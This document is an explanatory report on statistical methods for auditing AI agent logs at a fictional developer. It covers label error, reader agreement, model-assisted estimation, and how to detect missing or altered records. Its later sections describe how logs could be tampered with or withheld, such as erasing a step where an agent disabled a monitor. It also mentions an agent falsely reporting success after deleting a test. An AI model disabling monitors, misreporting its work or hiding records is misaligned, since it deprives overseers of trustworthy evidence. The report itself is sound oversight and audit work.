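The developer's labels are imperfect, but they make this estimate much more precise. An assurer who ignored them and read 800 random sessions would have a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 1.3 points would take about 4,600 sessions.

### Net and gross error

The net error in the example is 120,000 sessions, or 0.6 percent of the log. The gross error, which counts wrong labels in both directions, is 720,000 sessions, or 3.6 percent.

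Someone who only wants to know how much of the agents' work is research can look at the net error, but the gross error matters once anyone relies on individual labels. If the developer monitors research sessions more strictly than others, 420,000 research sessions did not get the stricter monitoring, and the 300,000 mistakes in the other direction don't make up for that. Breakdowns by team have the same problem, because one team's overstatement can offset another's understatement in the company total while both teams' figures are wrong.

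The net error in computing can also be large even when the net error in the number of sessions is small. Suppose the sessions wrongly labelled as research used a tenth of an accelerator-hour each, while the research sessions under other labels used 10 accelerator-hours each. Correcting the labels would remove 30,000 accelerator-hours from research and add 4.2 million, raising research from 30 to about 40 percent of all accelerator-hours.

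Whether the errors cancel also depends on the mix of work, which changes. In the example, the developer correctly labels 93 percent of the true research sessions and wrongly labels about 2 percent of the others as research. If those rates stayed the same while research grew to 60 percent of sessions, the developer would report 56.7 percent. If research shrank to 10 percent, it would report 11.3 percent. The errors cancel exactly only when research makes up about 24 percent of the log. So even if nobody changes the labelling process, one that looks accurate this quarter could noticeably understate a rapid rise in research next year.

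Classification errors may also lean one way from the start. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared a survey of American workers with measures built from AI services' chat logs, and found that the log-based measures tend to put too many chats into generic activities that many occupations share. A classifier with the same bias would label research sessions as ordinary programming or data handling, and few errors in the other direction would offset these mistakes.

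### Written criteria

Whether a label is wrong depends on the definition of AI research, and reasonable definitions differ. Chan and colleagues include safety and security research as well as capabilities research. Suppose safety research takes 6 percent of the fictional developer's research computing. Excluding it from the definition would lower research's share of all computing from 30 to 28.2 percent, even though the agents had done the same work.

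Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI research and development into more than sixty tasks, modelled on a database that American economists use to describe jobs. One subcategory covers maintaining the stability of systems that serve models to the public. Chan and colleagues describe a narrower process of choosing ideas, designing and running experiments, and analysing results. Repairing a server used by customers therefore counts as AI research and development under Epoch AI's list, but probably not under Chan and colleagues' description.

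The assurer should normally test the labels against the developer's own published criteria, and comment separately if those criteria seem misleading. If the developer has no written criteria, it and the assurer need to agree on some before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise, each time they disagree about a session, they will be negotiating over a figure that the developer has already published.

Criteria for how much AI leads the work are especially hard to write. Anthropic's headline figure depends on the boundary between levels 3 and 4 of Epoch AI's scale. At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of the work under close human direction, and a person makes the decisions and assembles the pieces. At level 4, "leads", a person may still correct the AI's course. Epoch AI calls rating tasks this way "quite subjective".

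If an agent writes and runs a whole experiment after one request, but a researcher interrupts six times to change its approach, the work could fit either level. The audit criteria would need to settle such cases in advance, perhaps by stating how many changes of approach count as close direction, and should include worked examples.

### Double reading and adjudication

Even with good criteria, readers make mistakes, and a small error rate among them can greatly inflate the estimated gross error. Suppose a single reader misjudges 2 percent of sessions at random. In the example, this reader would on average report 27.2 wrong labels among the 400 research sessions instead of 20, and 19.5 among the other 400 instead of 12. The corrected share would be 31.4 percent instead of 30.6, and the gross error 1.09 million sessions instead of 720,000. The gross error rises because most of the developer's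 labels are right, so the reader marks many more right labels as wrong than wrong labels as right.

The usual remedy is double reading, in which two people classify each session independently and without seeing the developer's label. A reader who knows the label may be inclined to accept it. If each reader misjudges 2 percent of sessions and their mistakes are unrelated, both will misjudge the same session only once in 2,500, and they will disagree on about 4 percent of sessions.

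A third person, the adjudicator, then decides the disagreements. The adjudicator should know the field and be able to question the employee who assigned the work. At half an hour per reading, reading 800 sessions twice takes 800 hours, and adjudicating the 31 or so disagreements adds only about 16. The method misses errors that both readers make. For example, if both think that all work on data pipelines is office work, they will agree on the wrong answer, and the session will never reach the adjudicator.

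### Measuring agreement

The assurer should also report how often the readers agreed before adjudication. Raw agreement can be flattering, because two readers will often agree by luck when one category is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two readers each call 30 percent of sessions research and agree on 90 percent of all sessions. Chance alone would give 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 58 percent agreement, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.76.

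Now suppose the two readers are looking for safety work, each finds it in 6 percent of sessions, and they again agree on 90 percent of sessions. Out of every 100 sessions, each reader labels six as safety work, but only one session gets that label from both. Chance alone would produce about 89 percent agreement, so kappa is only 0.11. A developer could truthfully report 90 percent agreement even though the label is close to useless.

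Kappa depends heavily on how common a category is, so the assurer should publish the full table of the two readers' answers alongside the kappa score. For a scale like Epoch AI's, weighted kappa treats ratings of 3 and 4 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 4.

### How well experts agree

Anthropic compared ratings by Claude and by its own staff of how far AI leads each task. According to Globaia, a website that charts data on AI progress, Claude and staff gave the same rating 59 percent of the time and were within one level of each other 97 percent of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35 percent of the time.

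This could mean that Claude is a more reliable rater than a colleague, if staff ratings scatter around a common view and Claude tends to land near the middle. But the percentages don't quite fit that explanation. If 59 percent of staff gave a task the same level as Claude, and the rest split evenly between the levels just above and just below, two random staff members would agree about 43 percent of the time (0.59² + 0.205² + 0.205²). An uneven split, or a mixture of clear and unclear tasks, would make that figure higher.

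The reported 35 percent could be lower by chance, if staff rated only a few tasks twice. The double-rated tasks may also have been harder than the rest, or Anthropic may have compared Claude's ratings with combined staff ratings instead of individual ones. An assurer would ask for the individual ratings, because how far to trust Claude's ratings depends on which explanation is right.

Whatever the explanation, one employee's opinion is a poor reference label on this scale, so the assurer would need several raters for each task. Agreement between Claude and the staff would also not rule out bias, because both could give AI too much credit. METR (2026), an evaluator of AI systems, made a related criticism of the staff survey used in Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its size and framing, and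 partly because earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

Raters would probably agree more often if the criteria relied on recorded facts, such as how often a person redirected the agent or whether a person wrote any of the final code. But these facts are only indirect evidence of who led the work. For example, a researcher who redirected the agent just once may have contributed the only idea that mattered.

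### Work that serves both safety and capabilities

Readers sometimes agree on every fact about a project and still disagree about its category. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it both easier to control and a better product. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI systems that find software vulnerabilities, which can help both defenders and attackers. An adjudicator can choose a label for such work, but there may be no single right answer.

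A classification that allows only one label per item, such as Anthropic's sorting of Claude Code sessions by main purpose, doesn't show how many items fit more than one. That is fine for a general picture of how people use a product, but when the split between safety and capabilities is contested, the assurer should let readers answer "both".

When Anthropic measured its own computing, it classified work as capabilities if it helped capabilities as much as safety, Globaia reports. According to IT之家, the safety share also left out some of the computing used for safety classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous requests and outputs. Anthropic therefore calls its 6 percent figure conservative.

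With such a rule, an assurer can test the figure by checking whether the company followed it. But outsiders can't tell from the rule how much work was borderline, so someone who thinks that half of all instruction-following research should count as safety can't adjust the 6 percent.

An assurer can supply the missing information by reporting a range. Suppose the assurer draws 400 random hours from the fictional developer's 12 million research hours and examines the job behind each one:

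| Purpose of the job | Hours in the sample | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 20 | 5% |
| Both safety and capabilities | 32 | 8% |
| Capabilities only | 348 | 87% |

Safety work is 5 percent of research computing if none of the mixed work counts and 13 percent if all of it does. Allowing for sampling error at both ends widens the range to roughly 3 to 17 percent. A sample ten times as large would narrow it to about 4 to 14 percent, but no sample could narrow it to less than 8 percentage points, because mixed work makes up 8 percent of research computing. Only a decision about what counts as safety work could narrow it further, and the assurer has no special authority to make that decision.

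Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published such a range for how the company divides its computing between capabilities and safety. Globaia reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of this split before METR had reached conclusions about it.

### How uncertain is the 26 percent figure?

Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August rests on about 15,000 tasks, which the company arranged into 378 lowest-level categories and had Claude rate. Anthropic's chart shows 90 percent intervals around this share, but according to Globaia the company did not publish them as numbers. An outsider can still calculate roughly how large the sampling error could be, using the ordinary margin for a percentage at 95 percent confidence:

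1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74 / n)

The answer depends on what counts as an independent observation:

| Independent observations | n | Margin of error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 15,000 | 0.7 points | 25.3% to 26.7% |
| Lowest-level categories | 378 | 4.4 points | 21.6% to 30.4% |

The truth is probably between these extremes. The categories average about 40 tasks each, and tasks of the same kind are likely to have similar levels of automation. If the correlation within categories were 0.3, as in the earlier example of actions within sessions, the design effect would be about 12.6 and the margin about 2.5 points.

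These margins are only illustrative because they give every category the same weight. Anthropic's weights may be unequal, which would increase the uncertainty. If 38 of the 378 categories carried half the total weight, the margin based on categories would be 7.4 points. But the categories may cover practically all of the company's model development rather than a sample of it. The choice of categories would then add little sampling error, and most of the uncertainty would come from the ratings.

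Neither margin includes the effect of any tendency for Claude to rate tasks too high.

Even a rater with no such tendency could distort the figure, because far more work falls one level below "leads" than at "leads" itself. The August figures put roughly 64 percent of the work at "collaborates" and 26 percent at "leads". Suppose Claude rated a tenth of the true "collaborates" work one level too high and a tenth of the true "leads" work one level too low. The true share for "leads" would then be about 21 percent, not 26. If Claude made only the upward mistakes, the true share would be about 19 percent.

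The earlier months are some evidence against upward errors on that scale. Globaia lists the monthly shares from March to August as 1, 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26 percent. If a rater had promoted a tenth of the "collaborates" work in March, that month's 1 percent share would mean that at most a tenth of all the work had reached "collaborates" by then. The error rate may have changed since, especially if tasks close to the boundary have become more common.

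Sampling error cannot plausibly explain a climb from 1 to 26 percent, but smaller steps are less certain. If all categories have equal weight, the rise from 22 percent in July to 26 percent in August means that a net of about 15 categories crossed the boundary. An assurer could have several raters examine the evidence for every category that moved and for a random sample of those that did not. To test the 26 percent figure itself as well as the latest change, the assurer would sample tasks from both sides of the boundary and correct the share for errors in each direction, as with the research sessions.

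## What does a sample add when an AI model has read the whole log?

Auditors began to sample because nobody could read every record. People would need 10 million hours to read the 20 million sessions in the invented log, at half an hour each, but an AI model could label all of them. This removes the original reason for sampling, though there may be others.

A full reading removes sampling risk because it leaves no session out. But the model will still make mistakes, which are a nonsampling risk. If it tends to mistake ordinary programming for research, it will do so throughout the log, and its figure for research will be precise but wrong. Reading the log again with the same model will mostly repeat the error. To find out how large the error is, people have to check a random sample of the model's labels.

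### Correcting the model's figure

Suppose a model labels 33 percent of all sessions as research. The assurer draws 1,000 sessions at random, and human readers classify them without seeing the model's labels:

| Model's label | Readers say research | Readers say something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 273 | 57 | 330 |
| Something else | 33 | 637 | 670 |
| Total | 306 | 694 | 1,000 |

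The model is wrong about 90 sessions, or 9 percent. It wrongly counts 57 as research and misses 33, so its share is 2.4 percentage points too high. The assurer subtracts this average error from the model's figure for the whole log:

corrected share = 33.0 - (33.0 - 30.6) = 30.6 percent

This is the difference estimation that auditors already use, with the model's labels in place of recorded amounts. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extends it to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients. The resulting confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model that supplies the predictions, but a more accurate model makes them narrower.

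The margin of error depends on how much the model's error varies from session to session. Each checked session has an error of 1 if the model wrongly called it research, -1 if the model missed it and 0 if the label was right. The variance of these errors is the share of wrong labels minus the square of the average error, so the 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √((0.09 - 0.024²) / 1,000) = 1.9 percentage points

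The model's 33 percent adds no sampling error of its own because it covers every session. If the assurer ignored the model and used only the 1,000 human labels, the margin would be

1.96 × √(0.306 × 0.694 / 1,000) = 2.9 percentage points

To match the smaller margin with human labels alone, people would have to label about 2,375 sessions. Using the model therefore cuts human reading by 58 percent, or nearly 700 hours for one reader.

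The saving arises because the model's reading of the whole log corrects for an unlucky sample. Suppose the assurer had happened to draw too many research sessions, so that the model labelled 35 percent of the sample as research and human readers labelled 32.6 percent. The human labels alone would give an estimate of 32.6 percent, but the model's error would still be 2.4 points and the corrected estimate would still be 30.6 percent.

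The corrected range, 28.7 to 32.5 percent, includes the developer's reported 30 percent but not the model's 33 percent. An assurer who trusted the model's reading of the whole log would have challenged a figure that the checked sample supports.

### How accurate the model has to be

The correction works even if the model is poor, but the savings can disappear. *PPI++* (2023) points out that inaccurate predictions can make the original intervals wider than those from human labels alone. Its remedy is to give the model's labels a weight, λ:

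corrected share = λ × model's share of the log + (human share of the sample - λ × model's share of the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the ordinary difference estimate, and a weight of 0 leaves out the model's labels. The best weight is the covariance between the human and model labels divided by the variance of the model's labels. In the example it is about 0.78, which reduces the margin from 1.9 to 1.7 points. Sampling separately from the sessions the model labeled research and from the rest, in proportion to each group's size, would give the same margin.

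In the next table, the share of wrong labels varies while the model's overstatement stays at 2.4 points. Using only the 1,000 human labels would give a margin of 2.9 points in every row.

| Wrong labels from the model | Margin with full weight | Margin with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.1 points | 1.0 points |
| 9% | 1.9 points | 1.7 points |
| 20% | 2.8 points | 2.4 points |
| 30% | 3.4 points | 2.7 points |

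Less common categories need a more accurate model. If safety work made up 6 percent of sessions and more than about 5.6 percent of the model's labels were wrong, giving the model full weight would widen the margin of error. For very rare events, 1,000 checks would probably include no cases, and the assurer would need the larger or more targeted samples described earlier.

In the financial audits designed by Shekhar and colleagues, an AI model gives each transaction a score that predicts its taint, and the auditor uses these scores as the sampling proceeds. If the auditor knows that the scores are close to the truth, it makes sense to select transactions in proportion to the recorded amount multiplied by the score. In simulations with scores within 10 percent of the true taint, this method needed fewer transactions than selection by amount alone.

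Auditors will seldom know this in advance, because a model trained on other companies' records may do worse on new ones. Shekhar and colleagues therefore offer a more cautious method. It selects transactions by amount, uses the scores only to reduce chance variation, and adjusts the weight given to the scores as results come in. They tested it on 200 simulated transactions, 40 of them large, with scores that were 90 percent true taint and 10 percent random noise. The scores greatly reduced how many transactions the auditor had to examine. The savings shrank as the noise increased, but the stated confidence holds however bad the scores are.

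### What can invalidate the correction

The checked sessions must not have been used to build or adjust the model. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), which uses the same correction for survey answers generated by language models, lists this independence among the method's assumptions. An assurer who tried 20 sets of instructions and kept the one that best matched the 1,000 human labels would underestimate the model's error. It is safer to adjust the instructions on a pilot sample and then measure the error on a new one.

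The developer must also finalize the model's labels before anyone draws the sample. If the developer learned which 1,000 sessions the assurer had chosen and corrected only those labels, the sample would contain no errors and the estimate would stay at 33 percent.

The margin relies on the normal approximation, which *PERRY* (2025) notes holds for large samples under mild conditions. As with reported totals, the approximation fails when the sample contains few errors. If all 1,000 labels were right, the assurer should instead use the auditor's limit for a clean sample, which would still allow an error rate of up to 0.3 percent, or 60,000 sessions.

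A correction calculated for the whole log may also be wrong for individual teams. With 50 checks in each of 20 teams, the margin of error for a typical team would be about 8 percentage points. Comparing quarters requires a new sample each quarter, because both the work and the model's mistakes may have changed.

### Evidence on labels made by models

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) shows how a model's judgments can correlate closely with human ones and still be biased in one direction. METR collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. One model summarised the agent's work in each transcript, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do that work without AI. Compared with the time staff spent, these estimates suggested that AI had sped up the tasks by a factor of about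 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

METR checked the model against 34 human estimates. Staff made 26 of them for their own transcripts, and one employee made the other eight from the resulting code changes and task descriptions. The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.83, and the model's estimate was typically within a factor of two or three of the human one. But in most cases the model's estimate was too high. A high correlation doesn't rule this out, because estimates that were all double the human ones would still correlate perfectly with them.

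METR suggests that the model's estimates were too high partly because it tended to assume that a task had succeeded if the user left without complaining. It also read each transcript separately, so it missed work that a later session undid. METR treats the resulting speed-ups as a soft upper bound. Thirty-four estimates are too few for a precise correction, and METR does not describe them as a random sample of the 5,305 transcripts.

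In the same study, METR used a small sample, as an auditor would, to check whether software had mistaken messages written by a model for messages typed by a person. It checked 100 random messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious errors. At 95 percent confidence, up to 3 percent of that user's messages could still have been misclassified.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies in which nobody could check the model's labels. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. They wrote questions, and Claude answered them for every conversation. To protect users' privacy, the teams could not read the conversations and received only the resulting categories and percentages. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories and that such errors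 are "hard to catch" under these conditions.

The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations that they could read. Some questions worked well there but gave misleading results on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic withheld all the results of one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected a wording problem. An assurer should therefore be wary of accuracy figures from other records, and draw the sample to be checked from the log under examination.

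Some of the errors predictably overstate problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. The instructions for describing categories also favour clear statements of harm, so ordinary legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable".

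An earlier manual check of the same tool, which covered only conversation topics, found that about 3 percent of conversations did not clearly fit their category's description. Anthropic did not validate questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions in the same way, and it advises against citing the accuracy figures for those questions. Similarly, evidence that a model can recognise computer programming would not show that it can judge whether an agent evaded a monitor.

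### Comparing labels with automatic records

In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, telemetry (data that software records automatically) showed code changes in more than 90 percent of the sessions that a model had labelled as coding. This is good evidence that most of these sessions involved coding, and it does not depend on labels from another model.

A session labelled as coding is not necessarily mislabelled if it has no changed lines, because the agent may have investigated a bug and found nothing to change. The 90 percent figure also does not measure how many coding sessions the model put in other categories. Checking those categories for sessions with changed lines would help, but such sessions would not all be mislabelled, since an agent that analyses data may also write code.

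Telemetry also cannot confirm why someone wanted the code. Bug fixes, new features, training experiments and work on a customer's website all change lines of code. Automatic records could therefore support a claim about how many sessions changed code, but a claim about how many served AI research still requires readers who understand the work.

The study's measure of success can also favour one group. Among sessions that produced code, managers had a slightly higher rate of verified success than software engineers. Anthropic suggests that the measure may partly explain this, because explicit confirmation from the user counts as a sign of success and managers may be more likely to give it. Correcting the average success rate would not remove any such bias from the comparison between occupations.

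Anthropic reports that its classifiers also agreed with "a strong reference model" on most sessions. This agreement is weaker evidence that the classifiers are accurate if they and the reference model tend to make the same mistakes.

### When the developer's model does the reading

An assurer may have to use the developer's own model, because the log may contain secrets that cannot leave the company or because that model may be the best available. Anthropic's 26 percent figure already depends on Claude's grading of work that Claude helped to do.

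This arrangement lets the developer influence the test by training the model in a way that shifts its labels, or by changing the model between quarters. The labels could also be biased without anyone intending it, because the model may apply its developer's view of what counts as research. An agent's false report of success may also mislead the model, as it might mislead a human reader in Zhang's example of the deleted software test.

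A model from another company would make deliberate tampering harder, but it might still make similar mistakes, particularly if it was trained on similar text and given the same instructions. The rate at which two models agree cannot show whether they share mistakes. If they agree on 96 percent of sessions, each could be wrong on 2 percent, with unrelated mistakes, or each could be wrong on 9 percent, with both making the same mistake on 7 percent of all sessions.

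Adding a third model and taking a majority vote has the same limitation. If three models each mislabelled 9 percent of sessions independently, the majority would be wrong about only 2.3 percent. But if all three made the same mistake on 7 percent of sessions, the majority would be wrong about at least those 7 percent.

Some safeguards are still worthwhile. The assurer can write the instructions, run a fixed version of the model and keep its full output. The model's input should include the agent's commands and their results as well as the agent's account of them. A second model can help find doubtful sessions for people to read, but the sessions on which the models agree also need random checks.

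If humans check a random sample of sessions, the assurer can use even a biased model from the developer, because the assurer can measure the model's average bias on the sample and correct for it. The corrected figure estimates what the human readers would have reported if they had read the whole log, so it cannot be more accurate than their labels. Suppose both the model and the readers count a kind of routine data handling as research, although the written criteria exclude it. If this work makes up 1 percent of sessions, the corrected share of research will be 1 percentage point too high, whether the assurer checks 1,000 sessions or 100,000.

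A more basic problem, which Anthropic raises, is that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. Reviewers who rely on a model's summary of a long session could repeat the model's mistakes. For many labels, the assurer can get better evidence by asking the person who assigned the work or checking what happened to the results. If people still cannot judge a label reliably, the assurer should say so, because agreement among models would show only that the models are consistent.

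### What audit rules require

Under US audit rules, auditors may test every item in a population, but a clean result is not automatically sufficient. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) cover "technology-assisted analysis", in which auditors use software to analyse electronic records. The amendments apply to PCAOB audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. They govern audits of financial statements, so they do not bind an assurer who tests an agent log, and the Board did not address AI-specific matters.

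Some commenters asked the Board whether testing a whole population and finding nothing suspicious provides enough evidence. The Board declined to answer in general because circumstances vary. In its example, an auditor uses software to match the quantities a company invoiced with the quantities it shipped. Because the company produced this information, the auditor may also need to examine a sample of outside evidence, such as customers' purchase orders and cash receipts. The case for human checks on an agent log is similar, especially if the developer supplied both the log and the model that read it.

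Software that examines every item may flag hundreds of them. The auditor must then determine whether the flagged items, individually or together, indicate misstatements or weak controls. It may be reasonable to group items with a common cause, such as differences between invoices and payments that all result from exchange rates. The Board does not prescribe how to select flagged items for further work, but the auditor must obtain enough evidence.

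Auditors who test only specific items must consider whether the rest could contain a material misstatement. For example, an assurer who read every session where the model and the developer disagreed would still have to consider the sessions where they agreed.

The amendments also require auditors to evaluate the reliability of information from outside sources that the company supplies electronically, because the company could have altered it. A cloud provider's computing bill would raise this concern if the developer forwarded it to the assurer. PCAOB (2025) staff guidance gives examples of how to apply the requirement.

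Guidance on AI is still developing. PCAOB member Christina Ho said in Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) that the Board had fallen behind and that audit firms needed clear principles for validating models, documenting their use and controlling quality.

In August 2026, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards used in many other countries, issued a draft titled *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response*. The draft would update the definition of audit evidence for digital records and clarify how existing principles apply when auditors use technology to obtain and evaluate evidence. The IAASB is accepting comments until 15 December.

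In November the IAASB published the first of four guides on managing the quality of AI tools, according to *International News* (2026) from ISCA, Singapore's professional body for accountants. The guides add no new requirements, but they are written for other assurance engagements as well as audits. Those other engagements could include examining figures about AI agents.

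## Can a sample reveal missing or altered records?

A random sample of the log cannot reveal sessions or jobs that the developer never logged. The PCAOB tells auditors who are looking for omitted items to select from a source that would include them. For example, an auditor can look for unrecorded debts from purchases by sampling payments the company made after the accounts closed and checking whether the company had recorded each debt. The auditor can look for unrecorded sales by starting from shipping documents.

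For an agent log, the source could be the cluster scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to chips), the bills for computing and model use, or the code repository. The assurer draws items from the source and traces each one into the log. Tracing from the log back to the scheduler tests whether the logged jobs ran.

### Tracing jobs into the log

Suppose the fictional developer's scheduler lists 2 million jobs that agents launched during the quarter. The assurer draws 1,000 of them at random and finds 970 in the log. The best estimate is that 3 percent of the jobs, or 60,000, are missing from the log. The auditor's factor for 30 deviations at 95 percent confidence is 40.7, so the upper limit is about 4.1 percent, or a little over 80,000 jobs.

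These figures count jobs, and the missing ones could be brief tests or large training runs. Before sampling, the assurer should compare the total hours in the scheduler and the log. If the scheduler shows 42 million accelerator-hours and the log shows 40 million, at least 2 million hours are missing from the log. Matching totals are weaker evidence, because double-counted hours in the log could offset missing ones. To test for that, the assurer can draw jobs from the scheduler with probability proportional to their hours and trace them to the log.

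The 30 missing jobs also need an explanation. If they all ran on a night when the logging service was down, the developer can probably list the other jobs from that night and restore them. If they all came from a team that had switched logging off, the assurer would have to ask what else that team did.

Each source covers only part of the agents' work. The scheduler does not list sessions that launched no jobs, which could be most of the 20 million. Bills for model use would cover those sessions, since every session uses tokens. The repository holds the code that agents wrote, so it misses experiments that left no code behind. The scheduler may also list an agent's job as human work if the agent used an employee's account, so the assurer should trace some of the jobs listed as human work too.

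The source must also be independent of the log. If the billing system gets its data from the log, any job missing from the log will also be missing from the billing records, so comparing the two will not reveal the omission. A developer that runs its own scheduler could delete a job from both the scheduler's records and the log. Physical measurements are harder to falsify. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, showed that a verifier can detect undeclared training by measuring the electric current that a chip draws, without relying on the operator's software.

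### Estimating what two lists both miss

An assurer with two overlapping lists of jobs can estimate how many jobs are on neither. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, put them back, and later catch more. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

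Suppose that in one week the scheduler lists 9,000 agent jobs, and the storage system lists 8,000 that saved files. Both lists include 7,600 of them. The scheduler therefore caught 95 percent of the jobs that the storage system caught. If it caught the same share of all jobs, the total is 9,000 / 0.95, or 9,474. The two lists together contain 9,400 different jobs, so about 74 are on neither. A shorter calculation gives the same result:

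jobs on neither list = (only on the first × only on the second) / on both = 1,400 × 400 / 7,600 = 74

The margin of error is about 19 jobs if being on one list does not affect a job's chance of being on the other.

That condition often fails. If another 1,000 jobs ran on a test cluster connected to neither system, neither list would change and the estimate would still be 74.

The method can also fail when some jobs are easier to record than others. Suppose there are 5,000 large jobs, each with a 99 percent chance of appearing on each list, and 5,000 small ones, each with a 50 percent chance. About 1,250 jobs, nearly all of them small, would be missing from both lists, but the formula would give only 275. Calculating separately for large and small jobs would correct this, because jobs within each group have the same chance of being recorded.

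Capture-recapture is useful for finding careless record-keeping but offers little protection against a developer that deliberately hides work, since the developer would try to keep it off both lists.

### When the developer may have altered the log

Now suppose the developer altered 1,000 of the 20 million sessions, and the assurer draws 10,000 at random. Each altered session has a 1 in 2,000 chance of selection. The probability that the sample includes at least one is

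1 - (1 - 1/2,000)^1,000 = 39 percent

Reading the sample would take 5,000 hours at half an hour per session, and the assurer would still be more likely than not to miss every altered session.

Even if the sample includes an altered session, the reader may not notice the alteration. In its safeguards glossary (2022), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, distinguishes the probability of selecting a falsified item from the probability of recognising it as false. The detection probability combines the two. If the assurer's readers recognised half of the altered sessions they read, the detection probability would fall from 39 to 22 percent. If they recognised one in ten, it would be 5 percent.

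The lower figure may be more accurate for a careful alteration. If someone deletes the step in which an agent disabled a monitor, the rest of the session can look ordinary. Sampling for altered records therefore depends on either a tamper-evident log, in which later changes leave a trace, or an outside record to compare the session with.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The auditor can rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, and in January the researchers judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

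### Keeping the selection unpredictable

As with a model's labels, the developer should finalize the sampling frame (the list from which the assurer draws the sample) before anyone selects the sample. Otherwise the developer could alter only the sessions it knew the assurer would not read.

The developer fixes the frame by giving the assurer a fingerprint of it. A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short code calculated from a file. In practice, nobody can change the file without changing the code. The fingerprints must cover the contents of every session as well as the list of session numbers, or the developer could rewrite a session after it is selected. The fingerprints of 20 million sessions, at 32 bytes each, take up 640 megabytes, and the assurer can store them without seeing the sessions.

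The two parties then draw a random seed in public, for example by rolling dice in front of witnesses. An agreed program generates the whole selection from this starting number, so anyone can repeat the draw later. A private draw by the developer would offer almost no protection. With 1,000 altered sessions and a sample of 10,000, about 61 percent of seeds would miss every altered session, so a developer could secretly redraw until it found a safe seed, which would take fewer than two attempts on average. A developer that knew the seed before fixing the frame could give the altered sessions numbers that the program would not pick.

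Finally, the assurer requires the developer to hand over the selected sessions by a deadline, perhaps within two days. The fingerprints already expose any session the developer rewrites after it has set the frame, so the deadline mainly limits the time anyone has to forge supporting evidence, such as approval messages.

Fingerprints can't reveal changes made before the log was fingerprinted. If the developer altered a session in January and fingerprinted the log in April, the altered version would match its fingerprint. Fingerprinting each day's sessions at the end of that day would leave much less time for such alterations.

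Some nuclear plants have long used a similar system. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) describes a "mailbox", a secure, tamper-resistant computer in which the operator declares the plant's status every day. Inspectors arrive at random times, open the mailbox and check that day's declarations. The operator also agrees to hold incoming and outgoing material for a set period, so that inspectors find enough of it on site. By the paper's calculations for a uranium enrichment plant, 6 inspections a year would require a holding period of 32 days, while 18 would require 11 days. A developer would similarly have to keep its raw records until the assurer had a chance to select them.

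Random visits can also catch work that nobody declared. Boyer and colleagues give the probability as

1 - (1 - T/T0)^r

where T is the number of days on which the undeclared work is visible, T0 is the number of days on which it could take place, and r is the number of visits. In their example, the work is visible on 19 of 351 days, and 13 visits give a slightly better than even chance of catching it. They also propose cameras to cover the interval between the announcement of a visit and the inspectors' arrival at the equipment.

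If the fictional developer ran unlogged agents on 7 days of a 90-day quarter, 9 random checks of what was running on the cluster would have a 52 percent chance of falling on at least one of those days. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take 37 checks. An assurer with a permanent connection to the cluster could make that many fairly cheaply, but the checks would have to be unannounced.

### Records that the assurer cannot examine

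The developer may say that a selected session is lost or too secret to show. Suppose the assurer selects 300 sessions to test a control, the developer withholds 12, and the other 288 pass. If the assurer ignored the missing 12, the upper limit on the deviation rate would be about 1 percent. Auditors ordinarily count missing items as deviations, which here gives a rate of 4 percent and an upper limit of more than 6 percent.

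Replacing the 12 sessions with new random ones would not solve the problem, because a developer could withhold every altered session in the sample and the assurer would never read one.

The PCAOB also expects auditors to consider why they could not examine an item. In tests of amounts, this includes considering what the reason implies about the risk of fraud and the integrity of management or employees. Twelve sessions deleted on one manager's orders would be more worrying than twelve lost in one disk failure, although both count as twelve deviations.

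A redacted session needs to be counted as a deviation only if the redaction covers something the test requires. Removing a customer's name usually leaves the purpose of the work clear, but removing the agent's commands may not. Before counting the session as a deviation, the assurer can offer to read it under tighter conditions. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. The IAEA's rules on "managed access" let a country protect commercially sensitive information as long as inspectors can still do the checks they need.

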